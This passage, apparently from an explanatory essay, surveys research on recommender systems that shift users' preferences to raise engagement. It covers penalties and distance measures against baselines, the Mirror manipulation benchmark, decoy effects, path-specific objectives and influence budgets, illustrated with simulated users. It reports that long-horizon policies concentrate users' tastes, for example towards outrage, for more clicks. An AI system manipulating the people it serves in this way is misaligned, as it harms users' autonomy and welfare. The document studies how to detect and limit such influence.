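Earlier policies have already influenced long-standing users, so a forecast that starts from their present preferences would leave that influence out. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a network that uses a user's later choices to estimate her preferences when she joined. Engineers can then simulate how those preferences would have changed under a different policy from the start.

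### Scoring a feed by other preferences

To measure how far a policy has moved people, the method compares the value of the chosen items under two sets of preferences:

D = sum over steps t of the expected value of (x_t · u_t − x_t · s_t)

Here x_t is the item the user chose under the new policy, and u_t represents her preferences at that point. The baseline s_t represents the preferences she would have had at that point under some alternative that the designers trust. In the news app, ten outrage items get 4.30 expected clicks from the changed user but would get 2.50 under her original tastes, so the distance is 1.80. For ten sober news items, the distance is zero.

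Carroll and colleagues judge preference change against two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, a baseline they call very crude because any change from it counts as suspect. The second is the preferences the user would have formed under random recommendations. Ideally, they would compare the user with someone who could take in the whole catalogue and develop preferences freely. They use random lists as a rough substitute because no policy is selecting the items for a purpose.

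They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the distances follow by subtraction:

| Policy | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Distance from initial | Distance from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
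| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

The unpenalised long-horizon policy produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But the items users chose under it would have had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences.

The penalised policies maximised the sum of the three values. Because each distance is engagement minus one of the other two values, this sum equals three times engagement minus the two distances. Losing a point of engagement therefore raises the sum only if it reduces the two distances by more than three points in total.

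Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the penalty reduced the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic policy. Companies celebrate live gains of less than 1%. The penalised myopic policy got more engagement than the ordinary one, but this may be luck, since the researchers say that pursuing the penalised score one step at a time leads to somewhat arbitrary behaviour.

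D isn't a distance in the ordinary sense because it can be negative, as it is in the table for the penalised long-horizon policy. On average, that policy's users ended up valuing their chosen items less than they would have at the start, so their preferences had changed. Gains and losses can also cancel out, and D ignores changes in taste for anything the user doesn't choose. For example, a feed could put someone off cookery, stop showing it, and still have a D of zero.

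### What the learned model missed

The simulation was designed so that manipulating users would increase engagement. Preferences were directions on a circle, and most users started near 130°. How consistently users chose, measured by β, peaked at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°, and a recommender can get more engagement from people who choose consistently. The simulated users also drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The long-horizon policy concentrated users' preferences in one small region, and the myopic policy did the same to a lesser degree. The test therefore shows that the method can detect manipulation where it exists, but not how often manipulating real people would increase engagement.

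The distances in the table also rely on the users' true preferences, which a company would have to estimate. For the unpenalised long-horizon policy, the learned model estimated the three values at 5.58, 1.28 and 2.05. These estimates give a distance of 4.30 from initial preferences, 43% below the true 7.57, and a distance of 3.53 from the random baseline, 59% below the true 8.58.

The model still ranked the policies correctly. The three values add up to 6.33 for the unpenalised policy and 16.05 for the penalised one, and the model's estimates were 8.91 and 14.87. The ranking was also right when Carroll and colleagues trained both policies entirely inside the learned simulator, as a cautious company would. But when the gap was smaller, the model got the order wrong. It rated the penalised policy trained in the simulator above the one trained on the true users. Estimates like these can separate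 a very manipulative policy from a mild one, but they are unreliable for choosing between two similar policies.

A company can check the method's predictions of what users will choose, even though it can't check the preferences the method infers against the truth. When the researchers deliberately gave the method a wrong choice model, these predictions got worse, which would also be visible in real data. The company could record the predictions before a live test and compare them with the results.

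### Do extra clicks go to things people already liked?

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduces Mirror, a benchmark that measures how many of the clicks an algorithm gets are on items users didn't initially favour. Mirror first shows each simulated user every item on its own and records the chance of a click. The items with the highest chances are the user's favourites. The algorithm then trains on past interactions and recommends items to the same users.

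Two numbers matter: the click rate C, and the share of clicks that go to favourites, F. The benchmark compares them with C₀ and F₀, the figures for an unbiased ranking, which orders items by the user's initial preferences:

manipulation score = exp( max[0, (F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F)] + max[0, (C − C₀)/(C + C₀)] )

The score is 1 if the algorithm gets no more clicks than the unbiased ranking and at least as large a share of its clicks on favourites. It can rise to e², or about 7.4.

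In one experiment, a neural network trained on real click logs played the users, and each list had five items:

| Ranking | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1 |
| DeepFM, which scores items separately | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM, which trains on pairs of items | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank, which considers the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
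| Order with the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of where SetRank's extra clicks come from. Per 1,000 items shown, the unbiased ranking gets 196 clicks, about 164 of them on favourites. SetRank gets 203, about 148 of them on favourites. So SetRank gets about 16 fewer clicks on favourites and 23 more on everything else, a net gain of 7.

The table also shows that an algorithm can score as manipulative when it is merely bad at finding people's favourites. LambdaFM gets fewer clicks than SetRank but a higher manipulation score, because the score rises whenever favourites do worse, even if the platform gains nothing.

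Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the effect to decoys. Suppose a traveller slightly prefers a fast, expensive journey to a slow, cheap one. Adding a decoy, a journey that is a little slower and more expensive than the cheap one, makes the cheap one look better. In an example from the first version of *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022), moving the favourite below the cheap journey and the decoy raised the click rate from 25.6% to 26.4% and cut the favourite's share of clicks from 50% to 24%. With an ordinary option in place of the decoy, the same move cut the favourite's share from 45% to 21% but did not change the click rate. The decoy therefore accounts for the extra clicks, but most of the favourite's loss came from its lower position.

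Neither effect requires a lasting change in the traveller, who might choose the fast journey again tomorrow from a different list. A click on an item shown alone also may not reveal a truer preference than a choice between several. Someone may click on the only headline on a page because there is nothing else to read.

The algorithms mostly reproduced the behaviour in their training data. As more of the data came from a strategy that maximised clicks, they got more clicks, and a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. If a company trains a myopic recommender on the logs of a manipulative one, the new recommender could therefore manipulate users in the same way.

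The first version of *Understanding or Manipulation* also measured change over several rounds, with users simulated from the logs of a NetEase game. Its measure compares a user's ranked favourites before and after, and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). A policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks produced a shift of 0.77. A policy that always followed the users' initial preferences produced a shift of 0.65, only 0.12 less. The paper concludes that real users can be manipulated in this way, but the experiment used only models fitted to real users' past behaviour.

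In 2023, Carroll and colleagues objected that the benchmark equated manipulation with any significant change in preferences. The revised version also requires the change to raise the platform's revenue, for example through clicks or purchases. This still counts the rock fan who came to love jazz as manipulated if she now listens more.

### Removing the reward without forbidding change

Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, which make a policy indifferent to whether users change, whereas a penalty discourages it from changing them. These objectives apply to what they call delicate parts of the world, such as political beliefs, where it is hard to say what outcome we want and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

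Ordinary training scores an action by everything that follows from it. A path-specific objective scores the action as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have after some default action:

score of action a = expected total reward if the policy takes a, but preferences develop as they would after the default

In a causal diagram, this removes the arrows through which a recommendation affects later preferences. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default course: simulate the user under a trusted policy, use a rule for how preferences tend to develop, or hold preferences at their present values. The last is the frozen click model from *Agent Incentives*, which is a special case of this approach.

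Their example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so it has nothing to gain from pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

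This flexibility helps a recommender when someone becomes interested in politics through friends, because the feed can follow her new interest. But the feed can also exploit changes in taste that it caused by accident. Suppose the news app holds tastes at their present values when it scores each choice, and picks one item in ten at random, with half of those random picks being outrage. After 20 items, 64% of users will have seen at least one outrage item by chance. Their chance of clicking on outrage is now 0.45, so the policy shows them outrage from then on, even though its scoring never rewarded changing their tastes.

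Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They doubt that this can be proved in advance.

They tested three versions in the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see. All three reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary population-based training, with similar accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. Interests still drifted under every version, and to some extent even under purely random recommendations. The researchers also left users' loyalty outside the delicate part because they considered it legitimate to build loyalty through good service. The incentive to keep predictable users and lose the others therefore remained.

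This method is also hard to apply in practice, because no experiment can measure a path-specific effect beyond a single step without further assumptions. The experiment would need a user whose next click responds to a recommendation but whose tastes develop as if she had never seen it. Designers have to simulate such a user, so this method, like the penalty, depends on a model of how preferences change.

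### A limit on influence

Instead of a penalty, designers could set a limit B and choose the policy with the most engagement among those with D ≤ B. Zhu and colleagues recommend this general approach of maximising a recommender's objective under a constraint on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran likewise want designers to govern how a system shapes people's preferences over time and to keep that influence within bounds.

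A penalty lets a policy change users a great deal if the engagement is high enough. A limit on the change prevents this, but which policies meet the limit depends on the baseline. Suppose a company must choose among the four policies in the first table with a limit of 3. The penalised myopic policy, with an engagement of 6.20, qualifies if change is measured from initial preferences, but only the penalised long-horizon policy, with 5.28, qualifies if change is measured from the random baseline.

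Errors in the learned model matter more when policies are checked against a limit than when they are ranked. With a limit of 5, the unpenalised long-horizon policy would pass because its estimated distances from both baselines are within the limit, but its true distances are far above it.

Like average watch time, an average distance can hide a few badly affected people. If a policy moved 2% of users by 7.57 and left the rest unchanged, the average distance would be only 0.15. Limiting the distance for each user would prevent this, but estimates for one person are much noisier than those for a population.

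It is also unclear which preferences the budget should cover. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Carroll and colleagues infer preferences from clicks, which are closest to short-term wants, and acknowledge that their method doesn't capture long-term preferences. A sudden interest in football clips during a World Cup could use up the whole budget, while a slow change in someone's values might barely count towards it.

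### No baseline is neutral

All these methods compare users with how they would have been in some other situation, the baseline. The news app shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the baseline is a feed that picks sober news or outrage at random. The chance that the user has seen outrage would be 50% after one item and 75% after two. Her average chance of clicking on outrage would therefore be 0.25 for the first item, 0.35 for the second and 0.40 for the third, and would keep rising towards 0.45.

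Under these preferences, ten outrage items are worth 4.10 clicks, so the distance is 0.20, compared with 1.80 for the same feed under her initial preferences. A policy trained to maximise value under the random baseline would show her sober news once and outrage from then on, because random recommendations would probably have converted her anyway.

A random feed also reflects whatever creators upload. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random recommendations moved users in the opposite direction from both trained policies. That probably explains why the long-horizon policy was further from the random baseline than from users' starting preferences.

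In 2024, Carroll and colleagues examined the problem more generally. They define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. They then compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
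| Those the person has at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock people in, or lead them somewhere they come to hate |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out helping people improve on that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit only doing nothing |
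| Those at each moment, counting only the next step | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it |
| Every possible set, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

Judging recommendations by a user's initial preferences fails in two ways, although it seems the safest choice. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, this rule favours keeping him a believer. If he later loses interest on his own, the policy that scores best under this rule is to convert him again.

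An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the other failure. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that scores everything by his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him one, even though he would by then be unhappy at every step. The rule was meant to remove any reason to change Derek, but in this case it gives the system a reason to do so.

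We can't determine mathematically which baseline is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could also describe a change that seems desirable. A formula that protects Bob from conspiracy theories would therefore also prevent someone else from changing in a way we would welcome.

It is unclear what "doing nothing" means for a feed, just as it is unclear what to compare against when we ask whether a recommender harmed someone. Kanwal and Tran conclude more generally that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder.

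A company doesn't always have to choose between baselines. In the 2022 simulation, the unpenalised long-horizon policy was the furthest from both, so comparing it with either one would have flagged it. When baselines disagree, users could supply one by saying in advance how they want to use the service. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, though earlier recommendations may already have influenced a long-standing user's answer.
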